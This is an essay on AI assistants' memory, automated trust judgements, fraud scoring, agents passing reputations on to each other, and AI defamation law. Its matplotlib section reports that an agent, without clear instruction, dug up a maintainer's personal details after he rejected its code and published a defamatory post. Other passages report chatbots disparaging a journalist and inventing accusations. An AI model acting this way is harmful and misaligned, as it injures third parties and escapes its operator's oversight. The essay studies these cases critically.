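An assistant's memory also contains information about people who have never used it. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference that ChatGPT should remember is "don't bring up Stan again". If a user connects a Gmail account, anyone who has emailed that user may be recorded too.

Names were the most common kind of personal data in the audit, but Dash and colleagues give no separate figure for people other than the participants. The people mentioned in the chats had no part in the participants' decision to donate them.

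Only the account holder can use the controls in ChatGPT's settings, so they don't help Stan. Stan may have rights under data-protection law, but would have to find out that the record exists before using them.

Suppose the buyer whose bicycle arrived late complains to an assistant that the seller is a crook. The assistant may save this gossip. A month later, while shopping for the buyer, it skips the seller's listing because it has formed a trust estimate from one side of a dispute. The harm is small while the note stays private, because this buyer would probably have avoided the seller anyway.

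The note may also be less accurate than the complaint. An assistant that records a request for similar bands as "User likes Nirvana" could record a complaint about a bent wheel as "the seller is dishonest". A user who finds a mistake in a note about themselves can correct it, but the seller, who knows how carefully they packed the bicycle, can't see the note.

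## How accurate and fair are automated judgements of whom to trust?

A note that a seller is dishonest does harm only when an assistant acts on it. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested how strongly five language models react to short descriptions of imaginary people by asking the models for decisions that depended on trusting those people. They put the same questions to about 1,000 human volunteers.

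### What models make of a description

In one scenario, a worker asked about a senior manager. In the others, a user asked how much to lend a friend who was starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's nonprofit, how many days to travel with a trip instructor, or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity. It also gave the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). There were 144 possible people per scenario, and Lerman and Dover ran each one 12 times with every model, or 43,200 runs in total.

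Each model first commented on the person, then gave its decision as a number, and finally rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. In the manager scenario, the models rated managers described as competent 3.58 points higher for competence than those described as incompetent. The gap in the volunteers' ratings was 1.57 points. For benevolence, the gap was 3.29 points for the models and 1.49 for the volunteers, and for integrity it was 3.22 and 1.28.

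The largest possible gap is 4, so the models took the descriptions almost at face value. That was reasonable here because the descriptions were true by design. It would be riskier to do the same with a note that an assistant wrote after hearing one side of a dispute.

The models' decisions were also more predictable. In the loan scenario, the ratings and demographic details together explained 23% to 64% of the variation in each model's loans, but only 4% in people's. Lerman and Dover acknowledge that part of this difference comes from the study's design. They asked each model the same question many times, whereas the volunteers were different people, who probably had different ideas of what a normal loan is.

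Demographic details hardly mattered in the manager scenario and made little difference in the babysitter one, where OpenAI's o3-mini would leave a child with a male babysitter for about nine minutes less than with a female one. They mattered much more when the decision was about money. The table shows how many dollars each characteristic added to a loan, compared with being a woman, a 20-year-old or a Christian, when the ratings of the three qualities stayed the same. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

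| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5,415 | 2,676 | 7,302 | 1,912 | 7,684 | (−4,270) |
| Aged 40 | 21,776 | 13,250 | 25,088 | 8,816 | 11,791 | (−3,000) |
| Aged 60 | 23,155 | 16,626 | 34,683 | 10,788 | 14,517 | (−4,174) |
| Muslim | −6,156 | −4,955 | (−554) | (−275) | (925) | (3,746) |
| Jewish | (3,017) | 1,749 | 13,860 | 2,619 | 13,094 | (4,518) |

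With GPT-5, one extra point of rated competence added $16,524 to the loan. Being 60 instead of 20 added as much to the loan as about 1.4 points of competence with GPT-5, and 2.8 points with GPT-4o mini. A lender might defend using age as a sign of experience, but using gender or religion is harder to defend.

The results also varied by model. Two models lent Muslims about $5,000 to $6,000 less than Christians, while the other three showed no clear difference. A company that switched its loan agent to another model could therefore change who gets the money without meaning to.

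The effects on donations were smaller. A 60-year-old founder received between $96 and $1,684 more than a 20-year-old, depending on the model. o3-mini gave Jewish founders $886 more than Christians, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2 Flash showed no clear difference. GPT-5 gave Muslims $113 more than Christians, although it had lent them less. How a model treats a group in one kind of decision therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat that group in another.

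Lerman and Dover conclude that the models showed stronger demographic effects than people did. Their data show that the models' effects were more consistent, but not that people are less biased. With only about 200 volunteers per scenario, the estimates for people are very uncertain, and some are large. For example, the volunteers donated $1,041 more to 60-year-olds than to 20-year-olds. That gap is larger than the gap for four of the five models, but it could be due to chance. Consistency still matters, because an applicant can avoid one prejudiced lender by going to another, but not if both use the same model.

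The models were better than people at judging kindness and honesty separately. In the loan scenario, the correlation between the two judgements was 0.87 for volunteers and 0.48 to 0.72 for the models. An agent that separates such qualities may be less likely to conclude that a careless seller is also a liar.

The experiment can't show whose judgements were more accurate, because nobody borrowed any money, so there were no repayments or defaults to check them against. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

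*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found demographic biases in older models. The models played a trust game in which they could invest up to $10 with another player. They trusted humans somewhat more than other agents, and an instruction not to trust the other player affected them more than an instruction to trust. A bad report about someone's conduct might likewise outweigh a good one, but the study tested instructions, not reports.

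### How a fraud score works

Banks and online shops scored trust automatically long before language models existed. A fraud-detection system looks at signals in a transaction, such as the amount, device, delivery address and number of recent purchases. It learns from past transactions how much more common each signal is in fraudulent purchases than in honest ones.

A simple scoring method multiplies the starting odds of fraud by a factor for each warning sign. Suppose 1% of a shop's orders are fraudulent, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. A new device is five times as common among fraudulent orders as among honest ones, and a new delivery address is four times as common. An order with both has odds of 20 to 99, or about a 17% probability of fraud.

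The multiplication is valid only if the two signals are unrelated among honest customers and among fraudsters. A student who leaves home may get a new address and a new laptop in the same month, and the system then counts one move as two pieces of evidence. More complex systems can learn such combinations, given enough examples.

The shop then has to turn the probability into a decision to approve, review or block the order. Say the order is for a $500 bicycle. The shop loses $500 if it approves a fraud and gives up $50 of profit if it blocks an honest customer. A phone call costs $5 of staff time and, to keep things simple, always reveals the truth. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the average costs are:

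- approve: 500*p*
- block: 50(1 − *p*)
- review: 5

Reviewing is cheapest when *p* is between 1% and 90%, so the shop phones the student. If the shop has no staff to make calls, it has to either approve or block, and blocking is cheaper once *p* passes 50/550, or about 9%. The shop then refuses the student, although five out of six customers with the same score are honest. Neither calculation includes the harm a refusal does to the student.

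### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, of whom 1% are fraudsters. Its system catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest customers:

1. There are 100 fraudsters, and the system flags 90 of them.
2. There are 9,900 honest customers, and the system flags 495 of them.
3. That makes 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15%, are right.

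The company could truthfully advertise that its system classifies 95% of customers correctly, yet 85% of the people it flags are honest. The share depends heavily on how common fraud is, which statisticians call the base rate. Here is the same system with three different groups of 10,000 customers:

| Fraudsters among customers | Fraudsters flagged | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
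|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

A company that tests its system on a sample with many fraudsters will therefore overestimate how often its flags will be right in ordinary business. Cutting false alarms helps a good deal. If 1% of customers were fraudsters and the system wrongly flagged only 1% of honest customers, nearly half of its flags would be right.

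A flag that is right 15% of the time is still useful, since it raises the probability of fraud from 1% to 15%. That is enough to justify a phone call, but not to justify recording the person as a fraudster. Sending that record to other companies without the base rate would be worse.

An honest person risks a false alarm with every trade. If each purchase carried an independent 5% chance of one, a customer who made 20 purchases a year would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that year. In practice, false alarms tend to affect the same people repeatedly, because someone who looks unusual once, such as a frequent traveller, still looks unusual the next time. They can also affect one group more than others. If the system flagged 10% of honest immigrants instead of 5%, and immigrants committed fraud no more often than anyone else, only 8% of the immigrants it flagged would have committed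 fraud.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax office ruined families by wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Between 2004 and 2019, it stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes.

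The Dutch tax office used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles of applicants, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022) explains. It also used dual nationality to classify people in its risk system, which the country's data-protection authority found unnecessary, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. Dual nationality isn't a record of anything a parent has done. The office should have deleted the dual-nationality data in 2014 but still held them on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported. The authority called the processing discriminatory and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

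The algorithm was only part of the cause. After 40 hearings, a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024) that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, so people who made small mistakes faced the label "fraudster" and higher fines. Money recovered from parents gave officials an incentive to look for more fraud, "even where none existed". The courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect people. The committee also found that government bodies had made matters worse by sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores".

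The tax office kept a separate blacklist of 270,000 people, the FSV, to detect fraud more generally. In the Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), the head of the data-protection authority said that over six years the office had "often wrongly labeled" people as fraudsters. The fine this time was €3.7 million. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a notice from the EU's board of data-protection authorities, lists breaches of the rules on accuracy and on how long an organisation may keep data among the violations.

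The Dutch tax administration did not tell people that they were on its list. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* describes how the office typically refused to let them pay tax debts in instalments, as other taxpayers usually could. Someone who had to pay the whole sum at once was more likely to default and so to look unreliable.

The repayment demands alone could ruin a family. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother whom the tax office accused of fraud. It ordered her and her partner to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When they fell behind, the fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. The article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the other Dutch News article puts the total at over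 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of those children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but repairing the damage has taken much longer. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that in November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The government has also had trouble working out whom it wronged. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper's finding, based on seven insiders and internal documents, that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims.

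### When a record protects people

People who know nothing about a stranger may fall back on prejudice, so refusing to keep records wouldn't make decisions fair. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017) sent booking requests to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. The gap was widest among hosts who had never had an African-American guest.

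Cui, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination in the Sharing Economy with Reviews*, tested whether reviews reduce racial discrimination against guests. They created fictitious guests who were identical except for their names and reviews, then asked hosts in three large American cities for a room. Without reviews, hosts accepted 47.9% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 28.8% from guests with Black-sounding names. With a single positive review, the rates were 56.2% and 58.1% respectively. The review raised acceptance by about 29 percentage points for guests with Black-sounding names and about 8 for guests with white-sounding names.

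Three further experiments, which brought the total to 1,801 hosts according to the journal version, *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, tested what it was about the review that helped:

- **A review that wasn't positive.** The gap was 21.4 points without a review. With one, Cui and colleagues could no longer detect a difference, though a small gap may have remained.
- **A blank review.** This also reduced the gap significantly, although it contained no words at all.
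- **The guest's own word.** When guests wrote that they were tidy and friendly, hosts still favoured white-sounding names by 12.8 points, which was statistically similar to the gap without such a claim.

The result for blank reviews is the most useful one for designers of agents, because a verified record that a dealing took place had much of the effect people usually expect from a score. Hosts seem to have needed only a sign from someone else that the guest had stayed somewhere before. Cui and colleagues suggest that seeing another host accept the guest may also encourage a host to do the same.

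A record can protect people from prejudice even when it contains damaging information. Some American states and cities bar employers from asking about criminal convictions on job application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr's preferred explanation is that employers who could no longer see applicants' records guessed at them from race, and overestimated the real difference in conviction rates. However, employers who did ask about convictions were 63% more likely to call applicants without one than applicants with one.

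The Dutch and Airbnb cases are consistent because their records contained different kinds of information. An Airbnb review describes how a guest behaved during an earlier stay, which gives the next host relevant evidence in place of a guess based on race. The Dutch risk system used nationality, so the record itself included a guess based on group membership. A record is likely to reduce prejudice if it covers a person's own relevant conduct and the alternative is guessing. It is likely to do more harm than good if it predicts rare misconduct from indirect signals and the people who rely on it treat a flag as proof. Prejudiced raters can distort even a record of relevant conduct, and the inflated ratings that Filippas and colleagues found would make it less informative.

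People also need a way to get a first record. At the acceptance rates in Cui and colleagues' first experiment, a guest with a white-sounding name would need about two requests on average to find a first host, while a guest with a Black-sounding name would need three or four. Cui and colleagues recommend that platforms encourage reviews for first-time users and link every review to a real transaction.

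### Low scores that confirm themselves

A score that is too high tends to correct itself, because others keep dealing with the person or agent and discover the mistake, but a score that is too low can last forever. If nobody deals with a seller, for example, the seller can't make the good deliveries that would show the score to be wrong.

The beta estimate can show how often this happens. Suppose an agent buys from a seller only while the estimate is at least 0.50, meaning that at least as many deliveries have been good as bad. If an honest seller's parcels arrive in good condition 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that the first one arrives damaged. The estimate then falls to 0.33, and the agent never buys from that seller again. Later runs of bad luck raise the seller's chance of ever being shut out to 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. For a seller whose parcels arrive safely 60% of the time,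 the chance is two in three.

An audit of the agent's records wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because every seller the agent had shut out would have more bad deliveries than good ones on record, as the rule requires.

Fraud systems have the same problem. When a shop blocks an order, it rarely learns whether the order was honest, so it can't count its false alarms or learn from them. Inspections can distort the evidence in another way. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each include 100 who made a mistake on a form. If officials check 80% of one group and 20% of the other, they will find about 80 mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. A system that learned from these results without allowing for the number of checks would rate the first group four times as risky and send inspectors back to it.

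The remedy is to keep testing some parties with low scores. Kamvar and colleagues' simulated file-sharers sometimes chose users with a score of zero. A shopping agent could buy a $5 pump from the seller whose bicycle arrived damaged. If 90% of that seller's parcels arrive safely, it would take 1.25 such purchases on average to bring the estimate back to 0.50. The agent would occasionally lose $5 to a real cheat. Shops and banks could likewise approve a small random share of the low-value payments they would normally block, and track the results. This is much harder for landlords, who can't start with a small transaction to see whether a tenant pays.

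It also matters how many buyers rely on the same record. If ten agents each keep their own record of the honest seller, each has a one in nine chance of shutting the seller out. The seller loses about one customer on average and almost certainly keeps most of them. If all ten share a single record, they will stop a real cheat after fewer victims. The honest seller still loses about one customer on average, but now has a one in nine chance of losing all ten, with nobody left to make the purchase that would correct the score.

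## What changes when an agent tells others what it thinks of a person?

An agent that remembers a cheat can protect its principal from being cheated again, but if it also tells others, it can protect people the cheat hasn't reached yet. Suppose a seller collects $50 from each new buyer and delivers nothing, in a market of 100 buyers who each have an agent. If the agents never talk, each of the 100 buyers can lose $50. If the first victim's agent warns the rest and they believe it, the other 99 buyers keep their money. Even if only one victim in ten reports the fraud, the seller cheats about ten buyers on average before a warning goes out.

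People already rely on private warnings when they face someone powerful enough to punish a complaint. They quietly warn trusted friends through whisper networks, which IAI's *Gossip is a moral good* describes as safer for the speaker because they leave no documented record. Agents usually communicate in text, which software can store and copy. An agent's warning can therefore last much longer than a whisper and reach people who know neither the sender nor the person it describes.

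### Can a chatbot gossip?

The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI Gossip* that chatbots already spread gossip about people. They define gossip as a speaker telling a hearer something about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge, typically judging that person for breaking some norm. "The seller is a crook" is gossip, but "the bicycle came on Friday" isn't. Gossip also tends to make the hearer feel close to the speaker, as if the speaker had chosen to confide in them.

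Krueger and Osler's main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In 2023 Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Friends and readers later sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots criticising him. Google's Gemini wrote that his focus on sensationalism could overshadow deeper analysis, and Meta's Llama 3 ended a long attack with "I hate Kevin Roose". AI researchers thought online discussion of the Bing affair had probably entered these models' training data.

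Krueger and Osler worry more about gossip between machines than about gossip from a machine to a user. A person who passes on a wildly implausible story risks losing the hearer's trust, which limits how far people exaggerate. Machines have no friendships to protect, so Krueger and Osler call their gossip "feral" and expect it to grow and spread without anyone noticing.

The Roose case is good evidence that chatbots criticise absent people to users, but weaker evidence that machines gossip with each other. What the chatbots said about Roose probably came from web pages in their training data, and nobody has produced a message about him from one chatbot to another. Krueger and Osler believe that no human critic had made the same accusations, but they don't describe a search, and many publications had discussed Roose's article. Machines can check gossip against their own experience, as ALIGN's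 agents did, but only if they have dealt with the person before.

One objection is that a system without intentions can't gossip. A stricter definition of gossip might require the speaker to believe that the absent person would mind, or to enjoy the telling. Krueger and Osler accept that chatbots are not conscious and have no such motives. They reply that the exchange still has the structure of gossip, and that a chatty, personalised assistant can make a user feel confided in even if the assistant feels nothing. They claim only that exchanges between two machines resemble gossip, since neither machine feels anything. Critics might prefer to call it slander or bad-mouthing, but Krueger and Osler answer that the boundaries between these are blurred among people too, and that the word "gossip" draws attention to a particular kind of harm.

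A chatbot can harm someone by speaking badly of them, whatever its motives. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant and gets a negative answer may quietly choose someone else, which Krueger and Osler describe as a "soft" blacklist. Whether the chatbot has motives matters more for deciding whom to blame. If it intended nothing, responsibility falls on the people who designed, trained or deployed it.

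### The matplotlib attack

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 after he rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which has about 130 million downloads a month. The project was receiving many poor contributions from coding agents, so it required every new submission to involve a human who understood the change. The OpenClaw agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request under this rule.

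The agent then searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. It published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It also ignored that Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

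The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

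Nobody has been able to verify this account. The activity log that Shambaugh compiled shows the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. That pattern suggests software was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent an instruction during those hours. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. But the operator admits giving the agent a public blog and barely watching it. They also kept it running for six days after the attack.

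The agent posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent's account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to keep a public record of the incident.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked only to the agent's post, not where people had read his reply or the full discussion. His count was informal, but it suggests that whose side readers take depends a lot on which document they find first.

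Shambaugh worries more about AI systems reading the post than about people reading it. A person who came across it would probably be puzzled and look into it, but an employer's chatbot might simply report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. Shambaugh gives no example of this happening, and when he asked several chatbots to research the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation.

But within days, the technology news site Ars Technica published another AI error about him. Its article on the attack attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. According to the AI Incident Database, one of the article's writers later said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh suspects that the software couldn't open his blog, which was set up to block AI agents. If so, an agent researching him might be able to read the attack but not his reply.

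### One complaint, counted three times

The late bicycle could cause similar trouble without any malice. Suppose the buyer's agent reports, "Arrived three days late with a bent wheel. The courier may be to blame." A second agent shortens this to "delivers damaged bicycles", and a third to "unreliable seller". A new buyer's agent finds all three messages. Two of them don't mention the courier, and the different wording hides that all three describe one delivery.

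How much this matters depends on how strong the evidence was to begin with. Say that one seller in ten is a cheat, and that buyers complain after 60% of purchases from cheats but only 10% of purchases from honest sellers. A complaint is then six times as likely if the seller is a cheat:

| What the new agent counts | Odds that the seller is a cheat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
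| One complaint | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Three independent complaints | 216 to 9 | 96% |

Three copies of one complaint are no stronger evidence than the original, as long as agents are equally likely to copy complaints about honest sellers and complaints about cheats. The probability that the seller is a cheat is therefore still 40%, but an agent that treats the copies as three independent observations puts it at 96%. Six in ten of the sellers it rejects on such evidence are honest.

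If an agent using the beta formula counts all three copies of the complaint as separate bad dealings, a new seller needs three good deliveries instead of one to get back to 0.50. If the third agent reports "unreliable seller" back to the buyer's agent, the buyer's agent may mistake its own complaint for independent confirmation and lower its estimate from 0.33 to 0.25.

Agents could avoid much of this double counting by attaching a purchase number to every report and counting purchases instead of messages. But every agent that passes on a report would have to keep the number, and language-model agents such as RepuNet's paraphrase what they hear, so they might drop it.

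Copying also makes lies easier to spread. Krueger and Osler expect people to plant gossip with chatbots, knowing that the software will pass it on. A rival of the bicycle seller would need to invent only one complaint if other agents repeated it and so seemed to confirm it.

### Corrections that don't reach the copies

Suppose the seller proves that the courier bent the wheel, and the buyer's agent withdraws its complaint. The withdrawal now has to reach every agent that received the complaint. If the complaint passed from the buyer's agent to a second agent, then to a third and a fourth, and each agent forwards corrections 80% of the time, the fourth has a 51% chance of receiving this one. If the buyer's agent instead sent the complaint directly to ten others, and each had an 80% chance of receiving the correction, the chance that all ten received it would be 11%.

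An agent that does receive the correction may not be able to use it. A beta score of 0.20 can come from three bad dealings and no good ones, or from seven bad and one good. Removing one bad dealing raises the score to 0.25 in the first case but only to 0.22 in the second. An agent that kept the score but not the counts can't tell which figure is right.

A model trained on the false report is even harder to correct, because changing the web page doesn't change the model. Even a correction that everyone sees can mislead. Ars Technica withdrew its article and apologised, but Shambaugh feared that a notice saying the story "did not meet our standards" would make readers doubt that the attack had happened. He reports that some did.

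Shambaugh still sees the retraction as an example of reputation working properly. Ars Technica could lose its good name and its readers, so it had a reason to correct the mistake. The agent's operator stayed anonymous and so risked much less, while Shambaugh was writing code under his own name.

### Who answers for a false report?

Zhu and colleagues, whose experiments are among the best evidence that gossip helps agents cooperate, warn that outside the laboratory, people could exploit gossip systems without safeguards to ostracise individuals unfairly or amplify biases. They call for transparency and ways to check whether shared information is true.

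A person harmed by a false report can sue for defamation, but courts are still working out how that law applies to AI. The law firm Benesch says the early American cases have struggled. In one, ChatGPT invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a nonprofit. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations* reports that Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true).

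A more recent case got further when a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed in July 2026 against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault (Claims Journal, 2026). The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. One is whether Google deliberately biased the model against Starbuck, which he says he learned from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory as a way of proving actual malice. It looks weak, since a chatbot that invents crimes could also invent facts about its own programming. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta was settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

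The same law firm describes a case closer to a bad seller rating. A Google tool allegedly displayed a claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company Wolf River Electric over deceptive sales, and customers left. The company is seeking more than $100 million. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reports that a federal court returned the case to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

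A German court has been more willing to hold the developer responsible. Google's AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The Munich court issued a preliminary ruling on 28 May 2026 (Zeller, *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements*) and treated the summaries as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). It ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, and Google announced an appeal (ASIS International).

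The defendants in all these cases are large companies whose products answered users' questions. None of the rulings settles who is liable when one person's shopping agent sends a false rating to another's. To bring a claim, Shambaugh would first have to identify the agent's operator, who had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Consumer-reporting law can give people access to some shared files about them, but a seller would need to know that the rating had been sent before asking to see it.

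## Why is scoring people condemned, and do the reasons apply to an agent's own records?

People who object to reputation scores often have China's social credit system in mind. China has no single score that decides each citizen's place in society, according to *China’s social credit score* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. In the popular account, the government calculates such a score from camera and internet data.

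### What China's system does

"Social credit" is a name for hundreds of different schemes, The Wire China (2023) reports. The basic idea is that government agencies share information and blacklist people and companies that break the rules. The lists cover specific, fairly serious offences such as fraud and excessive pollution, according to Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*. MERICS's *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* estimates that 10 million citizens and companies are blacklisted, and describes the system as fragmented, barely digitised and aimed mainly at businesses. The system's two main parts are a database of financial credit records and a tool for getting people to comply with legal and political requirements, according to Kuo's *Social Credit System in China* (2024).

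The myth of a national score may come partly from translators, who often render the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring". Some cities also ran pilots that scored residents. TechNode (2018) reported that in one pilot, people with high scores could skip the queue for ferries and rent shared bikes without a deposit. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, told TechNode that such scores had little effect because very few people knew about them.

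The blacklists are more troubling than the scores, because authorities use them for "joint punishment", in which several agencies penalise someone for an offence that one of them recorded. The French research institute Ifri (2019) warned that the penalties, which can affect access to certain jobs, might be out of proportion to the offence, and that local officials might enforce norms that aren't law. Ifri blamed much of this on older weaknesses in China's rule of law, since many countries keep criminal records and put penalty points on driving licences.

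Joint punishment can happen without a score. Someone can lose a job over an unrelated offence because of a list of true facts, just as the landlord's agent can refuse the bicycle seller a flat over a wheel that really was bent. Storing facts instead of scores is therefore not enough for an AI agent to avoid the objection.

### Information outside its setting

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed a theory of privacy that explains what is wrong with the landlord's decision. The argument goes roughly like this:

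1. Every social setting, such as medicine or trade, has norms about who may tell whom what, and on what terms.
2. People rely on these norms, and so does the setting itself. Patients who expected leaks would lie to their doctors or stay away.
3. Moving information into a different setting usually breaks the norms under which people revealed it.
4. Such a move is therefore wrong unless someone can show that the new use is better.

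*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every flow of information by five features. The table applies them to the late bicycle.

| Feature | Rating reaches other buyers | Rating reaches the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The seller, as a trader | The seller, as a possible tenant |
| Sender | The buyer's agent | A public registry |
| Recipient | Agents shopping for bicycles | The landlord's agent |
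| Type of information | How a parcel arrived | How a parcel arrived, read as a sign of unpaid rent |
| Terms | Traders know that buyers rate them | Nobody told the seller |

Nissenbaum treats a breach of the norms as a warning sign that doesn't settle the matter. She then asks whose interests the new use serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it helps the setting achieve its purpose. The landlord's use does badly on all three. It denies the seller a home, punishes them for something unrelated to renting, and gives sellers a reason to press every buyer for five stars, which makes the ratings less useful. A bank that reads the same ratings before lending to the seller's bicycle business has a better case, because careless deliveries may well predict whether the business will survive.

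Critics doubt that the theory can handle new technology. *Socially Disruptive Technologies* points out that some energy technologies arrived before there were any norms for them to break, and the same may be true of agents that rate each other's principals. Nissenbaum replies that one can weigh interests, values and purposes without comparing the new practice to an older one, but the result then depends heavily on who does the weighing. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) predicts that if courts adopted the theory, it would systematically favour data-hungry companies, which can afford to argue about what the setting is and can gradually shift its norms. If agents quietly passed ratings to landlords for ten years, tenants would come to expect it, and the practice would no longer break a norm. The theory seems better at spotting suspicious uses than at settling disputes about them.

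An agent can also do wrong by what it infers about someone, even if it tells no one. Nissenbaum discusses the American store chain Target, which analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers might accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows about a pregnancy. Similarly, a shopping agent might infer from late parcels and messages sent at 3 a.m. that a seller is ill. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold data doesn't automatically extend to what someone can infer from it.

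### Power over the people scored

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, are more concerned with who does the scoring. In the society they describe, as Zarsky summarises it in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, a small, powerful group makes crucial decisions about much of the public. The group develops its scoring scheme in secret, and the people it affects can't understand it. If anyone with such power should have to answer for it, scoring needs outside checks. Citron and Pasquale want regulators to be able to test scoring systems and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge the results. Otherwise, they warn, such systems could "launder biased and arbitrary data" into stigmatising scores. A landlord who turns the seller away out of prejudice might have to defend that decision, but citing a score of 0.33 would make it look based on evidence.

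*Big Data and Due Process* proposes similar rights for people whom data systems judge in secret. One purpose of due process is to stop those who write the laws from also judging cases under them. A scoring company fills both roles, since it chooses the criteria and applies them.

Defenders of secret scoring can argue that cheats would exploit a published formula, but that is a reason to keep it from the public, not from a regulator. Their stronger argument is that private buyers have never had to give sellers a chance to respond. Anyone may stop going to a shop without explaining why, and the shop usually survives because it has other customers.

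That no longer holds when many buyers rely on the same judgement. If one company's agents shop for 40% of buyers, a single mistake can cut an honest seller off from 40% of the market. The argument from power is therefore weak against one agent's private record but strong against a large company's shared one.

### Living for the number

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen calls this value capture. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and "the simplified version takes over" (Nguyen, quoted in Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

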